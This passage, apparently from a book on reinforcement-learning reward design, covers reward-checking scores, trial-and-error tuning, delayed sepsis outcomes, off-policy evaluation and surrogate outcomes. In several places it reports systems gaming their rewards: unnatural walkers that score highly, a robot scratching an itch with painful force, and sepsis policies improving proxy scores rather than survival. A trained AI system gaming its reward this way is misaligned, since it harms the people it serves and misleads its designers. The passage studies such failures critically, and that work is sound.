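Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with the returns of 10, 0 and −50 used above, and add a fourth option, a car that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes. Its expected return is 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, though a sensible person would choose the reverse. The reward and the person agree on the other five of the six pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

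The designer could try a larger penalty. If a crash scores −90, the risky car has an expected return of 0 and ties with the parked one. Then P = 5, Q = 0, X₀ = 1 and σ = 5/√30, or about 0.91. At −100, the risky car ranks below the parked one, and σ reaches its maximum of 1.

But with a penalty of 100, the reward still favours setting out when the chance of a crash is one in twelve. The coefficient doesn't reflect this because the list contained no gamble with a risk that small. It also gives every pair equal weight. Suppose another reward subtracts a point for completing a drive, so that parking comes first, and leaves the other pairs in the right order. It scores 0.67, the same as the original reward, though its car never leaves the garage and the original's sets out with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. A designer who uses the coefficient should therefore read the list of reversed pairs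 as well as the score.

The coefficient has two properties that a designer needs. Unlike several earlier measures, it doesn't require a correct reward to compare against. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding potential-based shaping also leaves the score unchanged, so two rewards that rank everything alike get the same score. For shaping, this holds only if the trajectories in each pair start from the same place. In the grid example, shaping adds five points to a trajectory that starts five squares away and two points to one that starts two squares away, which could reverse a comparison between them.

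### Does the score help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, using a small simulated world called Hungry-Thirsty. A creature lives on a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can't eat while thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random.

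Each participant received a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly from an expert on the task, and then had to choose the better of two rewards. They did this four times in each of three conditions, seeing only the rewards, the rewards with their coefficients, or both of these with a plot of where the two rankings differed. They picked the reward that trained the better creature 65 per cent of the time with the rewards alone, 93 per cent with the coefficients, and 95 per cent with the plot as well. Their average rating of mental workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.19 with the rewards alone, 1.96 with the coefficients, and 1.83 with the plot as well. The paper reports a 41 per cent improvement in choosing rewards that worked and a 1.5-fold reduction in workload, though its rounded averages give slightly more for both.

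Instead of asking a real expert, the researchers produced the ranking from the number of steps the creature spent not hungry, and they used the same number to decide which reward was better. So the study shows that practitioners choose well when given a score based on a correct ranking, but not whether real experts would rank correctly. The participants also chose faster with the coefficient, but the difference was not significant, and the timings leave out the work of producing a ranking. Three of the 11 participants made no mistakes even without the coefficient.

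A follow-up study removed two of these limits. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, which is harder than choosing between two finished rewards. One of the researchers had watched pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. Six participants saw the coefficient after every change of weights, and five saw only the returns. Systems trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the second group. However, the groups were very small, and the 20 per cent has a standard error of 20 points, as it would if one participant's reward led to success in every attempt and the other four led to none.

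Even with the coefficient, participants changed the weights an average of 44 times. Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a computer learn the weights from 148 of the researcher's comparisons. Agents trained on the learned rewards landed the craft on the pad 70 per cent of the time, about as often as agents trained with the weights people had tuned using the coefficient. Agents trained on the simulator's built-in reward landed it there 100 per cent of the time.

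### Tuning a reward until the system behaves

Most designers write a reward, train a system, watch what it does, change the reward and try again, without asking anyone to rank trajectories. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

But the reward may come to suit only one training set-up. Booth and colleagues showed this in Hungry-Thirsty, where a reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger. Then they changed one setting of the algorithm and repeated the experiment. If some rewards were better than others regardless of the setting, the two rankings should have been similar. When the discount factor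 went from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between them (again Kendall's tau-b) was 0.07, which is close to none. Some of that difference may be legitimate, since a different discount factor can change which policy is best. But the correlation was still only 0.11 when they changed the learning rate, which sets how large a step the algorithm takes after each experience and doesn't affect the task.

Changing the whole algorithm could have a worse effect. With one reward, creatures trained with the DDQN algorithm spent about 232,000 of a million steps without hunger, while those trained with A2C spent only 107. In thirty further runs, the gap narrowed to roughly 139,000 against 15,000, but the reward still worked only with DDQN.

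Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward and choose an algorithm for the same task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had thrown away an earlier reward that did much better with some standard algorithm. Of all participants, 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts. Most of the rewards were sound when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but fewer than half were sound when they were in opposite corners.

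One participant judged being neither hungry nor thirsty best and gave it 1 point, being both worst (−1), and being hungry but not thirsty fairly good (0.3). The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, collecting 0.3 on most steps. Each number looks reasonable alone, but the algorithm maximises their sum. Most participants (83 per cent) rated situations one at a time like this, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up. Comparing the whole trajectory of a creature that drank all day with that of one that ate would have exposed the mistake.

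Booth and colleagues advise designers to write two separate reward functions, one to define the task and one to help a particular algorithm learn it. The designer can then tune the second freely and judge the results by the first. Revising the first after watching a system is also legitimate if the designer has learned something about the aim, but not if the reason is that the algorithm was learning poorly. Ambience Healthcare's engineers made a legitimate revision of this kind when their model's write-ups drifted away from clinical language.

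Booth and colleagues studied only Hungry-Thirsty, which is a toy task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses more realistic tasks to examine systems that automate the trial and error. A language model writes several candidate rewards as code, a training run tests each one, and the model revises the best. In one round on a button-pressing task, the best of eight candidates produced a robot that succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. The researchers tested 30 design choices for such systems, some from earlier papers and some their own, on nine tasks. Only four of these choices clearly helped. The study tested methods for writing rewards, whereas Booth and colleagues tested the rewards themselves, but both show a similar pattern, in which a choice that looks good where it was developed often does little elsewhere.

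Automation also makes it easy to tune towards the wrong score. On simulated walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of the available benchmark reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple programs, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, and these scored about as well. One automated method, CARD, includes a safeguard much like the preference check. Before training on a new reward, it tests whether the reward ranks stored successes above stored failures.

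### Whose judgement, and of what

All of these checks use somebody's judgement as the standard. For a car, Knox and colleagues list passengers, taxi firms, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and residents among the people with a stake, and they expect the right weights to differ by region. Muslimani and colleagues' follow-up study shows how much a learned reward depends on who does the ranking. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, a reward learned from comparisons that favoured aggressive driving put almost no penalty on collisions, while one learned from comparisons that favoured timid driving penalised them heavily. Either reward could agree perfectly with the comparisons it came from, so a designer can't use the coefficient to decide which set of comparisons to use.

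People also disagree more about some qualities than others. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated clips of robots. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed its task, but at only 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. These figures are rough because they come from only two raters, both of whom worked on the paper. Even so, human judgement would be a less reliable standard for checking a reward for naturalness than a reward for completion.

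Some harm doesn't show up in a video clip. One simulated robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain, but force is hard to see on video. People's ratings of task completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's score on simple manipulation tasks, but only 0.36 on the assistive tasks, which included the scratching. People who rank trajectories therefore need relevant measurements, such as force, alongside the video.

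Even a perfect judge can only rank the trajectories they are given. A theorem about the method that learned the spacecraft's weights shows why this matters. If the comparisons contain no errors and some available reward fits them all, then in the limit the theorem considers, the best solutions are exactly the rewards that order every compared pair correctly. Those rewards may rank everything else in any way, so the choice of trajectories matters a great deal. In Hungry-Thirsty, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated at 0.83 with coefficients from 1,200, but the 12 were deliberately drawn from a mix of poor, middling and good behaviour, in a world of 16 squares.

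*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a reward based on satisfying simulated needs, which a computer search selected because it best helped agents solve a set of tasks. When the researchers added a free action that reset those needs, the agents' learning collapsed, and they did worse than agents trained on the task alone. The action hadn't existed during the search, so no comparison of earlier trajectories could have included it.

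Designers can search for situations that expose flaws in a reward before anyone uses it. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), He and Dragan had a program propose new driving situations in which a draft reward might go wrong, so that the designer could correct the reward. This worked better than picking situations at random or picking ones that looked difficult. One useful situation was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the draft reward led the car to crash. The designer in these tests was a simulation that already had the correct reward. A real designer would have to recognise the bad behaviour unaided, and the program can only propose situations that its simulator can represent.

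## Whether the outcome arrives in time to train on

A reward can agree with people's judgement of every trajectory and still be useless for training if nobody learns the result until the project is over. Treatment for sepsis, in which an infection makes the organs start to fail, involves this kind of delay. Doctors adjust doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure) for days, and they may not know for weeks whether the patient will live.

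*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that learned from hospital records to choose treatment doses. Its reward was 100 if the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care and −100 if not.

### Four durations

Four durations are easy to confuse, partly because people call several of them the "horizon".

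| Duration | What sets it | In the AI Clinician study |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a trajectory | How many decisions the task takes | Up to 72 hours, in 4-hour steps |
| Effective horizon | The discount factor | About 100 steps, or 400 hours |
| Delay before the outcome | The choice of outcome | 90 days |
| Time for the whole project | Budget and deadlines | No waiting, because the records were years old |

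The effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, because the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to that number. It is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999. A reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.37 at γ = 0.999.

Discounting depends on the number of steps, not the time elapsed. Ninety days is 540 steps of four hours, so a discount factor of 0.99 would shrink the reward for survival to 0.4 per cent of its value. Komorowski and colleagues instead attached the reward to the patient's last recorded step, where it retains more than 80 per cent of its value.

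Changing the length of a time step without adjusting the discount factor γ also changes how much the final outcome counts. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours, all with γ = 0.99. At the start of an 80-hour stay, the final reward for survival has a weight of about 0.45 with one-hour steps and 0.9 with eight-hour steps.

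### Why more users do not mean more rounds

A round of learning is one pass through the training loop, and it can't finish until the outcomes are in. The next round shows whether the change to the policy helped. If the outcome takes 60 days, about six consecutive rounds fit in a year.

Spotify wanted to recommend podcasts that people would keep listening to for two months, an outcome that isn't known until day 60. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) models the passage of time as the number of batches, and the number of users as the size of each batch. More users reduce the noise but don't shorten the wait. If 10 per cent of users stay with a podcast, a batch of 10,000 users gives an estimate of that share with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, and a batch of a million reduces the error to 0.03.

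A delay in feedback can do more harm when a service has more users. Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, argue that the length of the delay matters less than how many predictions the system has to make about a new item before any feedback arrives. On a popular service, a week's delay can mean millions of predictions about one new item.

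A large company can test a hundred policies at once, which works well if one of them is good. But reinforcement learning usually reaches a good policy through many small changes, each based on the results of the last. Enrolling new users every day produces daily results after day 60, but each one still shows the effect of a decision made 60 days earlier.

A simulator shortens the cycle by computing an outcome, so training doesn't have to wait for the real one. For sepsis, *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) trains a language-model agent against a learned model of patients, with a reward of 15 for survival and −15 for death. These outcomes are predictions, and the agent may learn to exploit the patient model's mistakes.

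Training on historical records removes the wait for outcomes, even late ones, because they are already known. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) used records to train one policy only to reduce pain and another to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. The second took no longer to train than the first. But however many times an algorithm goes through the records, they contain only the results of what doctors did. To find out what the new policy does, someone has to treat patients with it and wait for the outcomes.

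### Which decision caused the result

Suppose a patient dies after 18 dosing decisions. Working out which of them contributed to the death is called credit assignment. REINFORCE doesn't do this within a single trajectory. It weights every action by the same return, so 17 good doses are penalized as much as one bad one. Over many patients, the bad dose appears more often in the trajectories that end in death, but this can take a very large number of patients. If a better dose at one point raises survival from 80 to 82 per cent, it takes about 3,000 patients on each dose before the difference is likely to reach twice its standard error.

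Luck also makes the outcome harder to train on. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) point out in *medR* that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite the best care.

The AI Clinician uses a better method to assign credit to each dose. It sorts patients' measurements into 750 states and allows 25 combinations of doses in each. It uses the records to estimate how often each combination in each state leads to each other state, then works backwards from death and discharge. A dose gets credit for moving patients into a state from which more of them survive, whatever happened to any one patient later. But the 13,666 training patients supply roughly 197,000 decisions, an average of only about ten for each pairing of state and dose combination.

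Other researchers added rewards along the way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) uses the SOFA score, which rates how badly six organ systems are failing, and the level of lactate in the blood, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen. The reward for a step is

r = C₀ · [SOFA unchanged and above zero] + C₁ · (change in SOFA) + C₂ · tanh(change in lactate)

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the constants are set so that a stagnant or worsening patient loses points. The tanh function caps the effect of a sudden jump in lactate. The researchers kept these rewards small so that they would not outweigh the final reward for survival.

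*Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains a separate model to predict the risk of death and rewards each fall in the log-odds of that risk. A fall from 20 to 10 per cent earns about 0.8 points. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the difference between the first and last predicted log-odds, as in potential-based shaping. Shaping normally supplements a reward for the real outcome, but here there is no reward for actual survival, so the policy learns to lower the predicted risk.

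Both kinds of early reward help with credit assignment, but they are proxies. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds a simulator around SOFA, notes that the circulation score depends partly on the vasopressor dose, so the treatment directly changes the score. On the original scale, a patient on a high dose of noradrenaline scores 4 for circulation, while one with low blood pressure and no drug scores 1. Stopping the drug therefore improves the score at once, even if the patient gets worse.

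Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, defend their choice of 90-day survival on similar grounds. They say that long-term survival "is what matters to patients" and cite evidence that improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can lead to worse survival. Extra fluid, for instance, may raise blood pressure today but damage organs later.

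Xu and colleagues prefer to reward survival until discharge from intensive care. They argue that a system should be judged only on outcomes it can control, and that penalising it for a death 60 days after discharge could teach it that discharging patients is a mistake. This is a reasonable concern when learning from noisy data, but some late deaths result from the treatment, and a reward that stops at discharge counts those patients as successes. Training on more patients would average out the noise from deaths unrelated to the treatment, but it would not correct for the treatment-related deaths that the reward leaves out.

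### Outcomes that arrive and still cannot be used

Some outcomes are too rare to learn much from. Sun and Tang's 18,377 intensive-care stays include only 1,089 deaths, and the number of deaths limits how much anyone can learn. When deaths are rare, detecting a one-fifth cut in them by the same two-standard-error standard takes about 200 deaths in each group. Each group therefore needs about 3,200 patients if one in 17 dies, and about 200,000 if one in 1,000 dies.

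Outcomes can also go unrecorded when they happen after people leave. In the records that trained the AI Clinician, 11.3 per cent of patients died in hospital and 18.9 per cent died within 90 days, so about two in five of these deaths came after discharge. A hospital that recorded only deaths in hospital would count those patients as survivors. The larger database used to test the AI Clinician had no 90-day outcomes, so the test used deaths in hospital.

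Missing outcomes are a bigger problem when the policy affects who leaves. Suppose 60 users of an app rate it 8 out of 10 and 40 rate it 4, for an average of 6.4. If a change drives away 20 of the unhappy users, the average among the rest rises to 7.0, and an algorithm trained on ratings will make more such changes.

The world may also change before the outcome comes in. Mann and colleagues describe an online bookshop that wants to recommend ebooks people will finish within 90 days. New books appear every day, and by the time the shop knows whether readers finished one, it has missed many of the sales. Medicine changes more slowly, but the AI Clinician learned from patients admitted between 2001 and 2012, and doctors have since tested lower blood-pressure targets. A policy trained on old records may not suit a hospital's current patients and practices.

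### How a short horizon makes a correct reward short-sighted

A designer faced with long delays may shorten the horizon by lowering γ or ending each trajectory early. This makes learning easier, since the amount of data needed grows with the horizon, but it can also change the objective.

*Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a shop that wants as many sales as possible in a month. The system earns a reward for each sale, so the reward matches the shop's goal. But if each short customer session is treated as a separate trajectory, as seems natural, a recommendation gets no credit for sales in later sessions. The system then learns to recommend whatever the customer needs today and never shows them things they might come back for.

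Suppose this policy makes a sale in every session but customers visit twice a month, which gives two sales per customer a month. Another policy spends part of some sessions showing what else the shop sells. It makes a sale in four sessions out of five, but customers visit five times a month, which gives four sales. The first policy is better when judged one session at a time, with 100 per cent against 80.

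Mazoure and colleagues keep the short trajectories but add the estimated value of the customer's later visits as a bonus at the end of each one. If that estimate is right, even a system that looks only one step ahead can find the best policy. They estimate the value from customers' behavior under the old policy, so it may be wrong once the new policy changes that behavior.

### Judging a sepsis policy from old records

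Komorowski and colleagues trained the AI Clinician on part of a database of 17,083 admissions to a Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. On a scale from −100 to 100, they estimated the median value of treatment at 56.9 for the doctors and 84.5 for the AI Clinician. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, compared with the doctors' 17 per cent. Patients whose actual doses were closest to its recommendations had the lowest death rate.

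The size of the improvement is itself a reason to doubt it. Without discounting, a value of 84.5 implies that just under 8 per cent of patients die, and discounting would lower that figure further. In the test hospitals, 16.4 per cent died. The policy would have had to halve deaths from a condition for which, according to the study, 10 to 15 years of attempts at new treatments had failed.

Nobody treated a patient with the policy, so its value had to come from an estimate called importance sampling. This gives each past patient a weight

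w = Π π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_doctor(a_t | s_t)

which multiplies together, over all the steps, the probability that the new policy would have chosen the recorded dose divided by the probability that doctors would. The estimate is the weighted average of the patients' returns. Suppose the new policy always recommends one dose and doctors choose that dose half the time. Each match doubles a patient's weight, and the first mismatch sets it to zero. After 13 steps only one patient in 8,192 still counts.

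In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues measured this effect in sepsis records. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero, and these patients stayed an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. A policy of never giving either treatment scored best, because the only patients who matched it were those well enough to need neither. Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal, all members of the AI Clinician team, took part in this work.

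Gottesman and colleagues also tested the claim that patients do best when their doses match the recommendations. They redrew the graph of deaths against the gap between actual and recommended dose for two other policies, one that recommended random doses and one that recommended no treatment. Both graphs had the same U shape as the original, and for vasopressors the three were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses looks good on this graph.

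The learned policy was also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The new policies were trained on the same patients but agreed with the first policy on only 26 per cent of treatment choices.

In 2019 Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician, partly because giving no drugs often appeared to beat the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for no drugs counts only the healthiest patients, and that the same bias can't explain the AI Clinician's score because the program recommends more vasopressors than doctors do. That explains the odd result, but in making this argument they conceded that the method can favour a policy because of which patients happen to match it. They added that they had restricted the program to doses doctors had used fairly often. In 513 of its 750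 states, more than 5 per cent of patients had received the recommended treatment. That rules out wild recommendations, but if only one patient in twenty received the recommended treatment at each step, hardly anyone would match throughout. They also said that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

### What studies of 2025 and 2026 found

Larger databases have not solved the matching problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. It reports an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each patient's weight. This equals the number of patients when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 when a single patient's weight dominates. In one analysis of 44,894 patients, the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21 per cent of the patients, against a recommended minimum of 10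 per cent.

Sun and Tang found that shorter time steps let a policy respond faster to a failing patient but make it harder to evaluate, because it has more chances to depart from what doctors did. On the data used to choose between policies, the effective sample size reached more than 350 with eight-hour steps but only about 80 with one-hour steps. Estimated values were close to the maximum of 100 when the effective sample size was small and fell as it grew, so the highest estimates were based on little data. Most of the final policies scored within a few points of the doctors' 94.09.

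In one of two studies that compared early and late rewards, Xu and colleagues used data from 7,501 sepsis patients to train policies on survival alone, on SOFA (a score of organ failure) alone and on a mixture of the two. They evaluated the policies and the doctors with a different reward, which a language model had written. The survival-only policy scored −45, the SOFA policy −13, the mixture −18 and the doctors −55. Training on survival alone gave the lowest score of the three trained policies, but these scores don't show whether it would save fewer lives. Xu and colleagues also found that the SOFA reward tracked deaths poorly.

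Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, trained the same algorithm with several rewards on 25,370 intensive-care stays. One reward was survival alone. Another combined SOFA and lactate with a final reward for survival. A third came from a language model's ratings of discharge summaries, in which doctors describe the patient's illness. For all three policies, patients whose treatment differed more from the policy's recommendations were more likely to die, and the link was about equally strong (0.50, 0.50 and 0.48). The policy based on discharge summaries had the strongest links with faster recovery and lighter treatment.

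This resembles the comparison that misled earlier researchers, though Tan and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were and found only weak links for a random policy. They describe their results as associations, which can't show that following a policy would help. Another sepsis study, *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), still counts agreement with doctors among its measures of success because it could not test on live patients. A policy that always agreed with doctors would score well on that measure without improving treatment.

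### Counting rounds and outcomes before training

A designer can estimate in advance how much a project will be able to learn:

rounds = project time ÷ (enrolment + treatment + delay + analysis and retraining), rounded down

informative outcomes per round = trajectories × share with a known outcome × share with the rarer result

Suppose a group of hospitals has three years to improve its treatment of sepsis and wants to train on 90-day survival. It needs 180 days to enrol 2,000 patients, 3 days to treat the last of them, 90 days to learn who survived, and 30 days to analyse the results and approve a new policy. Each round takes 303 days, so the hospitals can complete three. If they can trace 95 per cent of patients and 19 per cent of those die, they will record about 360 deaths per round, or about 180 in each group if half the patients are treated under the new policy.

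To detect a relative change of δ in an outcome with probability p, each group needs about 8(1 − p)/δ² cases of the outcome. Detecting a one-fifth cut in deaths would take 162 deaths per group, which one round can just provide. Detecting a one-tenth cut would take 648, more than all three rounds together provide, and pooling the rounds would mean leaving the policy unchanged throughout. These figures are minimums, because with exactly that many cases, the measured effect of a real improvement of that size would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. The hospitals would need twice as many cases to detect it four times out of five.

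Historical records allow only one round, and the designer should use the effective sample size instead of the number of patients. The effective sample size depends on the learned policy, which doesn't exist yet, but the designer can calculate it for a policy that always makes the doctors' most common choice. In the sepsis records, that policy matched only 167 of the 3,855 patients, and a policy that departs further from normal practice will usually match fewer. At the rate for Gottesman and colleagues' learned policy, 17,083 admissions would give an effective sample size of about 110 patients, with about 21 deaths at the usual death rate.

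With a simulator, computing power limits the number of training rounds, but each check against real patients still takes 303 days. If that number is too low, the hospitals could compare two or three fixed policies in an ordinary trial, or look for an earlier measurement that predicts survival well enough to train on.

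## Replacing a late outcome with early measurements

A surrogate is an early measurement that predicts or replaces a later outcome. If Spotify could use ten days of listening in place of sixty, it could complete about 36 consecutive rounds of learning in a year instead of six. Doctors have used surrogates for much longer than software companies, and a heart-drug trial from around 1990 is the standard example of their risks.

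People who have had a heart attack often get extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who get many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors therefore prescribed encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled patients whose extra beats these drugs had already suppressed and randomly assigned each to the drug or a placebo. According to the trial's 1991 report in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3 per cent) over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). An algorithm rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have learned to prescribe these drugs.

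### When a surrogate can replace the outcome

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid surrogate. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment must tell nothing more about the outcome. If A is the action or treatment, S the surrogate, Y the late outcome and X whatever was known about the person beforehand, the condition is

P(Y | S, A, X) = P(Y | S, X)

The drugs in CAST did not meet this condition because they could set off fatal heart rhythms. A patient taking one of the drugs was in more danger than an untreated patient with equally few extra beats.

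The most intuitive way to meet the condition is full mediation, in which everything the action does to the outcome passes through the surrogate. A single measurement rarely captures every route, so researchers combine several. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, use a surrogate index, which is a forecast of the late outcome from all the early measurements together:

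Ỹ = E[Y | S, X]

The late outcome can be estimated from the early measurements, using old records that contain both. Suppose a newspaper looks at past subscribers who were still paying after six months, and finds that those who read a lot brought in $700 over three years and those who hardly read brought in $400. A new subscriber who received a discount, stayed for six months and read a lot would get a score of $700, two and a half years before the real figure is known. The newspaper can train a policy on these scores.

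The index gives the right answer under three assumptions. The first is that the new data come from an experiment that assigned actions at random, or at least in a way that depends only on X, and that gave every kind of person some chance of each action. The second is Prentice's condition. The third, comparability, is that the relation between the early measurements and the outcome is the same in the old records as in the new experiment. Under these assumptions, the average late outcome of an action a is

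E[Y | A = a, X] = E[ E[Y | S, A = a, X] | A = a, X ]
= E[ E[Y | S, X] | A = a, X ]
= E[ Ỹ | A = a, X ]

The first line averages the outcome over the possible values of the surrogate. The second drops the action from the inner forecast, which Prentice's condition allows. The third replaces the inner forecast with the one from the old records, which comparability allows. Because actions are assigned at random, the difference in expected outcome between two actions is caused by the actions. Yang and colleagues prove that every policy has the same value under the index as under the true outcome, so the same policy is best under both.

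The company can check the first assumption, because it runs the experiment. It can't test the second directly without waiting for the outcome. The third can fail because the world has changed, or because the action changes how a measurement relates to the outcome. For example, if only devoted subscribers read a certain section of the newspaper, reading it predicts loyalty, but an offer that sends casual readers there weakens the prediction.

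An index can identify the better action without accurately forecasting the size of each action's effect. If a discount would earn $50 from a certain kind of subscriber and the index forecasts $5, the newspaper still makes the right offer. Yang and colleagues show that it is enough for the index to correctly predict the sign of the difference between any two actions' effects, for every kind of person. The sizes matter when a budget limits how many people can receive the offer, because the newspaper then has to find the subscribers from whom the discount would earn the most.

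### How a forecast gets the sign wrong

Suppose a video service starts the next episode automatically, and average viewing rises by 0.10 hours a day. In past data, each extra hour of daily viewing was associated with 0.2 extra months of subscription, so the forecast effect is 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 extra months. But automatic play also annoys some households, who watch as much as before and cancel sooner. If these earlier cancellations shorten the average subscription by 0.05 months, the true effect is 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03 months.

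Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The action improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate normally goes with a better outcome, yet the action makes the outcome worse. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, point out that a direct effect of the action on the outcome can't be identified when the experiment doesn't record the outcome and the old records don't include the action. The service would have to find an early sign of the annoyance, such as how often people turn off automatic play, and add it to the index.

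A forecast can also fail when the action has no effect on the outcome except through the early measurements. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, use the example of free time, which makes people both watch more and keep their subscriptions longer. In an extreme case, only free time affects whether people stay, and each person's weekly viewing equals their hours of free time, plus two hours if a new feature is switched on. In the old records, people who watched for ten hours stayed longer than people who watched for eight, so the index forecasts that the feature will keep subscribers, even though it has no effect on whether they stay. Among people who watch for ten hours, those with the feature have two fewer hours of free time than those without it, so the action still helps predict the outcome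 and Prentice's condition fails.

Average viewing can also rise while the subscribers most likely to leave watch less. Suppose 80 per cent of subscribers would never leave, and a change to the service makes them watch an hour more a week. The other 20 per cent are close to leaving and watch half an hour less, and each lost hour lowers their chance of staying by 4 percentage points. Average viewing rises by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 hours, while the share of subscribers who stay falls by 0.4 percentage points. Bibaut and colleagues describe this pattern as an extreme case, but a service that adds more of what its keenest viewers like could easily produce a mild version.

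Hung and Chen partly correct for hidden causes, such as free time, by measuring things that reflect them. For example, in a job-training programme, test scores from before the training reflect ability, which affects both early employment and later earnings. On data from Job Corps, a US training programme, their method came close to the results of the real experiment in cases where the ordinary index was biased. The method still assumes that the action has no direct effect on the outcome.

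### Discounts at the Boston Globe

Newspapers often offer discounts to keep subscribers from cancelling, and the effect on revenue takes years to appear. Yang and colleagues tested the surrogate index on this problem with *The Boston Globe*. In August 2018 they cut the price for 806 of about 45,000 digital subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. They chose these subscribers at random, but used a model to predict who would cancel and gave those people a better chance of a discount.

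The discount immediately costs the newspaper about $15.50 per person and makes money only if people stay longer at full price afterwards, so early revenue is a poor guide to its long-term value. The index combined revenue over the first six months with the number of articles each subscriber read in 20 sections of the website. A policy trained on its three-year forecasts would have given the discount to 21 per cent of subscribers, for an estimated gain of $40 per subscriber compared with giving it to nobody (95 per cent confidence interval $10 to $75).

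The second experiment began in July 2019 with about 95,000 subscribers, of whom 5,688 received one of six offers. The first policy helped determine who got an offer, and the offer itself was picked at random. The policy trained on the results would send nothing to about a quarter of subscribers, a thank-you email to another quarter, and one of the two smallest discounts to nearly all the rest. It would rarely use the larger discounts or the $20 gift card. The estimated gain was $30 per subscriber. The paper estimates the total gain from the two experiments at $4–5 million over three years, but this is a forecast based on the same index used to choose the policies.

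Eighteen months after the first experiment, the researchers had the real revenue for that period and could run a better test. They trained one policy on the real revenue and another on the index's forecast of it, then judged both by the real revenue. The policy trained on the six-month index earned $8 less per subscriber than the one trained on the real outcome, with a confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more, and the two made the same choice for 72 per cent of subscribers. Policies trained on revenue alone, over any period from the first month to the first six, did not detectably beat the newspaper's existing practice of offering nothing. Neither did a policy trained on an index that used only the first month's data, which is unsurprising because the discount lasted for eight weeks, so nobody had yet reacted to the return of the full price.

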